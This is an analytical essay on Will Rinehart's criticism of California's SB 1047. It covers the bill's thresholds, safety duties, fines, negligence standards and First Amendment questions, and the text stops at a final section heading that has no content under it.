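# Will Rinehart's Criticism of California's SB 1047

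## The bill and Rinehart's essays on it

Will Rinehart is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. In 2024 he also wrote Techne, a weekly newsletter on technology policy at the online magazine The Dispatch. That year he argued repeatedly against Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. He wrote in The Dispatch in May that if he were drafting it, he "would probably scrap most of this bill". He also thought much of it probably violated the First Amendment. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

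Rinehart worked in technology policy before he wrote about the bill. His International Center for Law & Economics biography, *William Rinehart*, lists earlier posts at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, the American Action Forum and TechFreedom. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024), he recalls that he dropped out of a master's program in new media and communication and studied economics instead. His case against SB 1047 is nonetheless mostly legal.

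### What the bill set out to do

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it, which in California means that these advocacy groups promoted it from outside the legislature. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens with findings that AI could advance medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, but that without proper human control, future systems could help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or weapons for cyberattack.

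Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised voluntarily, in a release from his office titled *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The release lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, among the bill's supporters. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

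### How it would have worked

Most of the developers' duties turned on the risk of "critical harm". Four kinds of event counted, provided that an AI model caused them or materially enabled them:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions, that results in mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
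- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a person;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The drafters excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. They also excluded harm done by a model together with other software if the model contributed nothing material.

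The duties fell only on developers of a "covered model", which the final text defined as one whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, and the computation used to train a model is usually measured by counting them. In May, Rinehart cited estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, about a fifth and a half of the threshold. He expected the next generation to cross it. The version he was reading had no cost floor and also covered models of similar performance. Under the final text, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing threshold by regulation from 2027, but it could not have removed the $100 million floor.

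Developers often build on existing models, for example by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on additional data. This adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model and become its developer. Fine-tuning with fewer operations could produce a "covered model derivative", a class that also included plain copies and copies combined with other software. The definition of a derivative did not include copies whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less, unless they were combined with other software.

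The developer had several duties before training began. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, with reasonable cybersecurity. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or derivative it controlled. Rinehart calls this a kill switch. It also had to write and follow a "safety and security protocol" and publish a redacted version. The protocol set out the developer's safeguards, how it would test for the risk of critical harm, and the conditions in which it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to answer for compliance, and the developer had to review the protocol every year. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means doing what a reasonable person would do in the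 situation. This standard replaced an earlier demand for "reasonable assurance" in August 2024.

The bill would also have barred developers from offering a covered model to the public, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Early versions exempted developers from most of the duties if they ruled out dangerous capabilities, but legislators later removed this "limited duty exemption." From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

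The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to assess whether a customer with enough capacity to train a covered model intended to do so. Rinehart compared this to the know-your-customer rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. The bill defined a large cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that minimum size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

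The enforcers of these rules changed between versions of the bill. Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024), written for the law firm's clients, described the July version. It would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee compliance, issue guidance and revise the thresholds each year. The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have sued for penalties, damages and, in special cases, the deletion of a model. Legislators cut the Division in August. Under the final text, developers would have sent their compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, who could also have brought civil suits. The final text kept a Board of Frontier Models to approve the regulations that redefined covered models. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute,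 for researchers and start-ups.

### From introduction to veto

Rinehart published his essays at different points in the bill's passage, as its text kept changing. The dates and the two Senate votes below follow the legislative history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. That history lists the Assembly vote as 48-16, but Wiener's office announced it as 49-15 on the day of the vote.

| Date (2024) | Event |
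|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 22 March | Rinehart's essay on the legality of an AI pause |
| 9 May | Rinehart's first essay on the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes the bill, 32-1 |
| 5 August | Rinehart's essay on four fault lines in AI policy (AEI's date) |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill, 49-15 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments, 30-9 |
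| First week of September | Rinehart's second essay on the bill |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill applied strict standards to any large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

Legislators amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August. When Rinehart published his May essay, the latest text was from 30 April, and six more rounds of amendments followed. His August essay came out before the last two rounds, which brought the large concessions. Only his September essay deals with the bill that reached Governor Newsom, so some of his sharpest objections from May concern provisions that were not in that version.

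AEI republished the newsletters with its own dates, which can be several days late. Techne published the May essay on 9 May, but AEI's copy, *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), is dated 14 May. AEI's copy of the September essay is dated 9 September, although Rinehart wrote in it that the Assembly had passed the bill "last week".

### The four essays

The March essay, *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, supplied the legal argument that Rinehart later used against SB 1047, though it does not mention the bill. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Rinehart (2024) asked what law would let a government impose such a pause. He found no clear authority in the Defense Production Act, which the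 Biden administration had used to make developers share safety test results, or in the president's emergency powers. Congress would probably have to pass a new law. Even then, he argued, court decisions that treat software as speech might limit what Congress could do.

In May he applied that reasoning to California in an essay that covers the bill itself more fully than the other three. It goes through the definition of a covered model, the duties before training and before release, the exemption, the fines and the constitutional problems. Wiener had defended the bill by arguing that legislators had let new technology grow unchecked over the past decade and should learn from that. Rinehart thought the decade had instead shown that technology rules impose serious costs, so legislators should wait for clearly established harms and fit the law to them.

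He also endorsed a passage by the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought the bill was meant to satisfy a small group of people worried about human extinction and called parts of it "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". The passage is unfair to the bill in one respect, because Ball wrote of models that cause "tens of millions in damage" when the threshold was $500 million, a figure Rinehart quotes earlier in the same essay.

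In the August essay, Rinehart explains why he thought the two sides kept talking past each other. The essay grew out of about a dozen meetings with people from the AI safety movement. Nearly all of them told him they were motivated mainly by existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Rinehart complained that they knew little law. Only one had heard of the First Amendment problem, and that person had read about it in Rinehart's own work. The sample is small and informal, and he presents it as a report of conversations, but he also uses it to explain how a bill he thought would "probably not survive the courts" had come so far with so little legal discussion.

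In the same essay, Rinehart objected to more than the bill's drafting. Advocates kept telling him that society had to get ahead of AI, and he traced this to the precautionary principle. By his account, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the principle a formal basis in 1974, when they showed that a risk-neutral society should favour caution because it keeps later options open. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added in 1994 that a society also gives up returns while it waits. Rinehart put great weight on those lost returns. If advanced AI reduces mortality, he wrote, people should be willing "to bear even large existential risks". Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to oppose SB 1047 however well it is drafted, but Rinehart's legal objections do not depend on it.

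In September, with the bill on its way to Newsom, Rinehart reviewed the amendments and concluded that "the core of the bill remains the same". In *California's High-Stakes AI Bill Lacks Legal Awareness*, he proposed reading the bill from the viewpoints of an overly cautious company lawyer, a judge who has to rule on it, and an official who wants to stretch its powers. He used this approach to argue against Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, two prominent bloggers who supported the bill. He admired both but thought they were naive about how agencies and courts behave. He also argued that if these models are as dangerous as some people claim, the federal government should regulate them. The federal AI Safety Institute had just announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before release. Rinehart thought such agreements were "far better than SB 1047", though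 he disliked the growing closeness they showed between AI companies and government.

Congressional Digest reprinted part of the March essay in its May issue, under the heading *Pros and Cons of Regulating AI* (2024). Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, quoted the May essay's call for precisely tailored laws on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, as a warning to California's lawmakers. Rinehart also discussed how government would regulate AI in *Technology and Society with Will Rinehart*, an episode of Richard Morrison's podcast, but the episode's description does not mention SB 1047.

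Rinehart wrote mostly about the bill's duties, vague standards and legality. He often says the rules would be costly, but in these four essays he never estimates how much compliance would have cost a developer. He says very little about open-source developers, who publish a model's weights for others to download and modify, and neither essay devoted to the bill discusses them. In August he described himself as "fairly pro-open source" because he saw open models as part of the search for safe AI, but he did not connect the remark to SB 1047. Other opponents gave the subject far more prominence. On the Chamber of Progress page, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation objects that open-source developers would be indefinitely liable for whatever hostile users later trained their models to do.

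## What compliance would have required and cost

Senator Wiener promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" for the largest models. Rinehart answered in May 2024 that nothing about the bill looked like common sense to him, and that safety advocates had been "dramatically underplaying how extensive these requirements would be". As evidence, he cited the bill's list of duties and the fines for breaking them.

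### The duties in the May text

Rinehart's list of duties before training includes three that stayed in the final text: cybersecurity, a kill switch, and a safety and security protocol with a yearly review. A developer would also have had to:

- implement all "covered guidance";
- hold off training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
- take any other measures "reasonably necessary" to prevent or manage dangerous capabilities.

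Before release, the developer would have had to test what the finished model could do, put safeguards in place, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The catch-all duty to take other necessary measures would have applied again at this stage. The amount of work would have depended partly on what a court considered reasonable.

Rinehart's summary is fair, though it omits some of the work the bill required. The California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, contains the passages he quotes, though it is one round of amendments older than the version current when he wrote. Rinehart attributes the "covered guidance" to the Frontier Model Division alone, but the April text also included industry best practices and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers had to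 describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and those who sold access to a covered model had to publish their prices.

To avoid most of this through the limited duty exemption, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. Rinehart does not mention that a developer could also claim the exemption for a model that scored lower on every relevant benchmark than an already exempt model and was no more capable overall. Once one company had established an exemption for a strong model, others with weaker models could have relied on it.

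The know-your-customer rule would have put a separate burden on cloud companies. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment and contact details, and the internet address and time of each access. It would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to deploy a covered model, check the information every year, and keep the records for seven years in case the state asked for them. Rinehart thought the rule might conflict with federal law, but its cost looks modest, because few customers rent computing power on that scale and a cloud company already holds much of this information about anyone it bills.

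### The fines

Rinehart called the penalties "remarkably steep". He said they were 10% of the model's training cost for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each one after, so three violations could cost $70 million.

He does not mention that these penalties were ceilings. The California Senate text set them at "not exceeding" those shares of the cost to "develop" the model, excluding labour. If salaries made up $30 million of the $100 million, the ceilings would drop to $7 million and $21 million. But the development cost could include more than the final training run, and courts could add damages. A judge could order the deletion of a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fines had no such condition, so in principle a developer could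 have owed millions for a paperwork failure. Legislators later narrowed the penalties.

### Which models the bill covered

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations equals 100 billion petaFLOP, the unit of 10^15 operations that Rinehart uses, compared with 21 billion for GPT-4. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, gives Wiener's reasons for choosing that threshold. The average performance of AI models rises predictably with training computation. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener therefore thought it prudent to start testing for such capabilities above 10^26. President Biden's executive order on AI already used the same threshold for its reporting rules.

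Rinehart worried more about the second half of the definition, which covered models of similar performance. He read it to mean that once a model crossed the threshold, any model that matched it on common benchmarks such as ARC or HellaSwag would also be covered, "creating a cascading downward effect". He expected this to include the small language models that Microsoft was developing, which scored well for their size.

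Rinehart's quotation leaves out the words "in 2024", which matter most for this claim. The full clause covered a model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Because that standard was fixed, a newly covered model did not become a new standard for still smaller models to match, as a cascade would require. The clause also depended on the performance one could expect from a given amount of computing power, so a good score on one test would not obviously have qualified a small model.

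Coverage would still have spread to smaller training runs, only more gradually. As training methods improve, developers need less computation for the same performance. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a developer could have matched a 10^26-operation model from 2024 with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and 1.2 × 10^24 in 2028. The spring text had no cost floor to exempt cheap models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the clause was meant to keep dangerous models covered as training became more efficient. That makes sense if the danger comes from what a model can do, but the clause would also have placed the duties on companies with much smaller budgets.

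Rinehart had a stronger case when he called the wording convoluted. If the largest models had used about 10^25 operations, nobody knew what performance the clause referred to. A small model can look equal to a large one on easy benchmarks, where all good models score near the top. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and that such thresholds would become obsolete within a year. Legislators later removed the clause.

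### The threshold in 2026

The coalition was too pessimistic about the date, but the threshold would now miss some leading models. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), presented data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many used "considerably less", in Anthropic's words. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed the threshold.

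Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models if used alone, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

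Rinehart had expected the next generation of models to exceed the bill's threshold. The final text would have covered fewer models than he feared, though Anthropic would still have had to meet every requirement for any model above both thresholds. The benchmark clause he criticised would probably have covered the rest, since the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024.

State officials could not easily have fixed the final bill through regulation, because they had no power to change its $100 million cost threshold. Training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when policymakers first proposed that number of operations in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper on how AI could reduce the cost of regulation. A run of 10^25 operations would have cost about a tenth as much, so the bill would not have covered it.

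### The supporters' answer

In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous." It reasoned that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million, that the risk assessments matched what developers already claimed to do, and that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. However, the committee was describing the June text, which had a cost floor that the May version lacked.

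The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the bill's duties as "basic precautions", such as safety testing and cybersecurity, for models that would cost over $100 million to train. It also applied that figure to models of similar capability, although the bill's early text did not guarantee that threshold for them. Rinehart seems right on this point that advocates understated the bill's reach.

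*SB 1047*, a post in the newsletter Accountable AI, argues that the major laboratories had the means to comply because they were already spending billions of dollars a year on models and had invested heavily in safety work. It concedes that nobody could be sure what following "all covered guidance" would involve.

Much of this disagreement is about how much of the required work companies were already doing. If a company already tested its models for dangerous capabilities, the bill would have added only the cost of documenting the tests, certifying them and defending them in court. Rinehart counts all the duties without considering how many of them companies had already taken on. Supporters relied on companies' own accounts of what they did, but a voluntary test costs less than a legal duty because a company can drop it when a deadline is near.

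### What caution costs

In August Rinehart discussed the benefits society loses by regulating early. Arrow and Fisher's case for caution and Dixit and Pindyck's addition together imply that a year's delay is worthwhile only if the expected losses it prevents exceed the benefits it postpones. Rinehart thinks advocates of precaution often leave out the postponed benefits. As an example he cites Apple, which had just released new iPhone software in Europe without its AI product because of the rules there.

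The paper on automated compliance cites stronger evidence for the general point, from a working paper on the European Union's privacy law. It found that after the law took effect, about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and consumers' benefit from apps fell by about a third. But that law applied to app makers of every size, while SB 1047 was aimed at a handful of very large developers.

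SB 1047 would also have held models back only for as long as testing and safeguards took, or while an unreasonable risk remained, which is different from a pause. Rinehart never estimates how long that would be. His call for a culture more tolerant of risk does not answer Arrow and Fisher either. Their argument rests on irreversibility, so it holds even for a risk-neutral society, and extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible loss.

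Rinehart replies that the premise is too vague to use. He quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who objected that people announce their probability of AI doom without defining it, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who recommends "radical agnosticism" because every specific scenario is unlikely. The complaint is reasonable for the conversations Rinehart describes, but it applies less to the bill, which never required anyone to estimate the chance of extinction. The bill listed particular harms and attached a $500 million figure to some of them, although the April text gives no number of deaths for "mass casualties".

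Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, took the opposite view. In a statement that Rinehart quotes, he said a lack of public trust was holding the industry back, so safety standards would help society get the best from AI. Neither of them estimates the size of the effect.

### Rinehart's estimates for other rules

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) tried to estimate the compliance hours required by three other measures, though not SB 1047. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed for two California privacy rules and a federal proposal that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The table gives the hours per company in the first year.

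| Rule | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California rule on automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting by AI developers | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources". For the first year, this is true of Claude and mostly true of Grok, but ChatGPT's ranges begin below the official figures in both California cases, and its federal estimate is also lower. The pattern is clearer for later years. For risk assessments, officials estimated 18 to 36 hours a year, while the chatbots' estimates ranged from 40 to 240. When Rinehart described the results again in June, he said only that the first-year figures were often similar and the later costs higher.

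A bigger problem is that his dollar totals are far higher than the yearly costs he quotes would imply. He quotes an official cost for the risk assessments of $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million a year afterwards. That adds up to at most $765 million over ten years before discounting, but he gives a discounted total of $4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for the rule on automated decisions are about ten times what the yearly figures imply. His estimates in hours do not depend on this calculation.

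The federal rule is the closest of the three to SB 1047, because officials expected it to apply to no more than 15 companies. Three trade associations told the Commerce Department that its estimate was too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The government's estimate of 333 hours would cost about $33,500 at $100.61 an hour, the lawyer's wage in California's official assessment. Wan's figure is about 17 to 24 times as high, but the rule did not obviously apply to Wan's company.

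In June 2025 Rinehart applied the method to New York's RAISE Act, a bill much like SB 1047 that legislators amended before it became law. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works roughly 2,080 hours a year, so the first year would require between half and one and a third full-time employees.

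Rinehart does not convert these hours into dollars. At the same lawyer's wage, the highest first-year estimate of 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000, or 0.28% of a $100 million training run. At $395 an hour, the market rate Rinehart quotes for software engineers, it would cost $1.1 million, or 1.1%. If SB 1047 had required a similar amount of staff time, the expense would have been small for any company it covered.

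Staff time may well be the smallest part of the cost. The calculation leaves out auditors' fees, the computing power and specialists needed for testing, security good enough to stop sophisticated attackers, and delay. A company that pays 10% a year to finance a $100 million model loses about $830,000 for each month the model sits unused, nearly three times the cost of the lawyers' hours, and the lost sales could be much larger. Under the May text, a first fine could have reached $10 million, 35 times the cost of those hours.

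The chatbots' figures are weak evidence even for the hours. Rinehart took the idea from a study that simulated 1,052 real people using long interviews with them, but he had no such interviews for his simulated compliance officers. He also did not test the method on an older rule whose real cost is known. In June he suggested that the wide range of answers showed how unpredictable the RAISE Act could be. The range could just as easily come from the chatbots, since Claude's estimate for the federal rule was four times ChatGPT's. Rinehart acknowledges the limits, calling the March estimates "heroic" and useful as a "gut check".

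AI may also make some of this work cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will increasingly run safety evaluations, write the required reports and watch for incidents. They would help less with physical security, tests that need human attackers, or a waiting period fixed by law.

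## Vague standards and the bill's legality

In May, Rinehart complained that SB 1047 was "riddled with reasonableness standards, which are notoriously tricky to define in the law". He repeated the complaint about the final text in September, in an essay AEI republished as *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024). That text required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent "unreasonable risks", so before training a model they would have had to guess what a judge might later call reasonable.

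### Reasonable care and the Learned Hand formula

Rinehart illustrated the problem with a comment from Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. The commenter applied the Learned Hand formula, a common way of describing negligence, named after the judge who set it out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under the formula, a person must take a precaution if its burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

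B < P × L

The commenter put the loss from an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, a rough value for the global economy, and its probability at 10%. The expected loss is then $10 trillion, so a developer would have to take any precaution that cost less than that. Rinehart called the result absurd and said this is what happens when legislators try to mandate such ideas.

The calculation assumes that a single precaution would remove the whole risk, but the formula compares the burden of a precaution with the reduction in risk it achieves. A measure that cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points would justify spending 0.00001 × $100 trillion, or $1 billion. That is a ten-thousandth of the commenter's figure, but still ten times the minimum training cost of a covered model. A weaker version of Rinehart's point still holds, because if the possible loss is large enough, the formula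 would require very expensive measures for reductions in risk that nobody can measure.

Courts would probably have considered smaller losses. The commenter conceded that lawsuits would follow lesser events such as cyberattacks, since nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe. A safeguard that lowered the probability of an attack at the bill's $500 million threshold by one percentage point would justify spending up to $5 million, which a company training a $100 million model could plan for.

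Doctors, drivers and manufacturers are held to the same standard of care, although no statute lists every precaution they must take, and plaintiffs already invoke it against AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's negligence suit against OpenAI over a user who was later arrested for bomb threats and assault. It is still unclear what the standard requires of an AI company. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) said another suit against OpenAI, like several others filed in the preceding months, rested on "untested theories" of product liability.

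The final text of SB 1047 gave judges somewhat more guidance than they have in an ordinary negligence case. They would have had to consider the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar developers. A company that wrote a good protocol and followed it would have had evidence of its care. But a negligence suit normally begins with an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have applied the standard to plans written before a model existed, which would have given Rinehart's "overly compliant" company lawyer good reason to worry.

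### The dispute with Mowshowitz and Alexander

Rinehart called Mowshowitz's and Alexander's analysis of the bill "grounded in rationalism rather than legality", referring to the online rationalist community that Alexander's earlier blog had helped build. He gave several examples of what he thought they had missed.

Rinehart's first example was a pricing clause that legislators later removed. It required companies that sold computing power or access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and it banned "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity". Mowshowitz wondered why a law would forbid things that were already illegal. Rinehart replied that the whole point of the clause was to regulate rates. It reminded him of the long fight in telecommunications over "total element long-run incremental cost", a method regulators used to set what local telephone companies could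 charge competitors to use their networks.

Rinehart was right that a mandatory uniform price list is a form of price regulation. But Mowshowitz had described that requirement correctly, and his joke was about the ban on unlawful conduct. The telephone comparison is also weak, because the clause as Mowshowitz described it let companies choose their own prices.

Rinehart's other examples were federal agencies. He wrote that the Federal Communications Commission had been in and out of court for two decades over how it interpreted its authority. The Food and Drug Administration had tried to regulate tobacco using its power over "drugs" and "devices". The Supreme Court rejected that attempt in 2000, so the example also shows that courts can stop an agency that overreaches. Rinehart acknowledged that recent Supreme Court decisions had made such attempts harder, but those decisions concern federal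 agencies and would have done little to restrain a California agency.

The warning applied more to the May version of the bill than to the September version, because by then legislators had removed the new regulator and left officials with fewer powers that they could interpret too broadly. Officials could still have changed the computing threshold, and the Attorney General could still have argued in court for a strict interpretation of reasonable care.

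Alexander had raised much the same worry. His post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* cites Richard Hanania's argument that courts gradually made the Civil Rights Act much stronger than anyone had wanted. Alexander admitted that SB 1047, too, could turn out "excellent or terrible" depending on who interpreted it. Rinehart quoted that admission but left out Alexander's answer that this bill "seems better-written than most" and is clearer than comparable rules in medicine or aerospace. Alexander had contrasted well-intentioned people with idiots, and Rinehart added that a well-intentioned agency can overreach too.

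Both bloggers also wanted changes. Alexander asked legislators to clarify the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, since nobody can test a model before it exists. He worried less about the vague benchmark clause, because companies could ask officials about doubtful cases and a judge could settle the rest. Mowshowitz proposed tighter definitions and listed regulatory capture among the bill's risks, but he expected a good, flexible regulator to cope if the drafting problems remained. Rinehart's criticism is strongest against that expectation, because the law would outlast the officials who first applied it.

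### The First Amendment

Rinehart's main legal claim rested on the First Amendment's protection of speech. SB 1047 never became law, so no court ruled on it, and the best evidence on his claim comes from cases about other laws.

Rinehart relied on two cases from the 1990s, when the federal government restricted exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, objected to needing a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the program's source code was speech and ruled against the licensing rules. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put his own encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

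Both precedents are weaker than Rinehart suggested. Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The judges had also declined to extend their reasoning to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the government's interests against the burden on speech, and did not strike down the export rules.

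Rinehart also cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who wrote that there is "a good (though untested) argument" that a company has a First Amendment right to train a model on a dataset it built without breaking copyright law or a contract. Rinehart acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never ruled on the question. The Chamber of Progress was less careful, claiming that the Court had consistently treated programming language as protected speech and citing one case about indecent material online and another about violent video games.

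Rinehart thought Villasenor's analysis could "just as easily be extended to most of SB 1047", but that is doubtful. The analysis is strongest against a ban on training, and the closest provision in the bill was the early rule against starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A duty to protect a model from theft does not stop a company from learning from its data. In September Rinehart added that a mandatory kill switch "inherently involves the First Amendment", but he did not explain why. Ordering a company to shut a model down might restrict speech, but requiring it to have the ability to do so restricts speech much less.

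In June 2024, three law professors answered the free-speech argument in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024). They disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy, but all three thought the constitutional objection "quite weak". They argued first that publishing a model's weights rarely counts as expression. Courts treat conduct as expression when someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it, but no human writes a model's weights, and experts can barely interpret them.

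The professors made a similar argument about what models write. Developers design a chatbot to produce text on almost any subject, including facts they do not know and opinions they reject. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, for instance, although OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it. They concluded that models are better understood as tools people use to express themselves, which get some constitutional protection but less than speech does.

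They expected courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to regulation of such tools. A law passes this test if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. The Supreme Court has accepted much smaller aims than preventing mass casualties, including preventing petty crime. The law also need not be the least restrictive one possible. They noted that a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year is constitutional even if it stops protesters from burning effigies.

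The professors accepted that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional, and that SB 1047 itself might have failed if regulators had rejected every safety certification unread or deliberately set impossible standards. Their argument is most convincing about model weights and less complete about users, who have their own right to receive information.

Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned with AI risk and favour strong regulation, reach a similar conclusion. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, and text that people use a model to create, but not the weights. A rule requiring government approval before a model's release might be a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, but they expect courts to allow such a rule if the procedure is fair. SB 1047 did not require the state's approval,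 though the Chamber of Progress had called it an unconstitutional prior restraint. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and faced a lawsuit if they judged it badly.

Two later rulings favour the professors' reasoning over Rinehart's, but they have not settled the matter, and neither concerned a safety law for AI developers. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and gave weight to Congress's judgment about national security. That May, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida refused to hold at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

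Rinehart missed what may have been a better argument, that developers could have challenged SB 1047's requirement to publish their safety protocols as compelled speech. In August and early September 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of two other California laws, one that required online businesses to report on risks to children and one that required social media companies to explain how they moderated content. In both cases the judges objected that the state was forcing companies to speak about contested subjects. A court might have distinguished the technical safety of a model from opinions about harmful content, but this challenge would not have depended on whether weights are speech. Elon Musk's company xAI later attacked California's disclosure law for training data as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney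 General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

### Customer records

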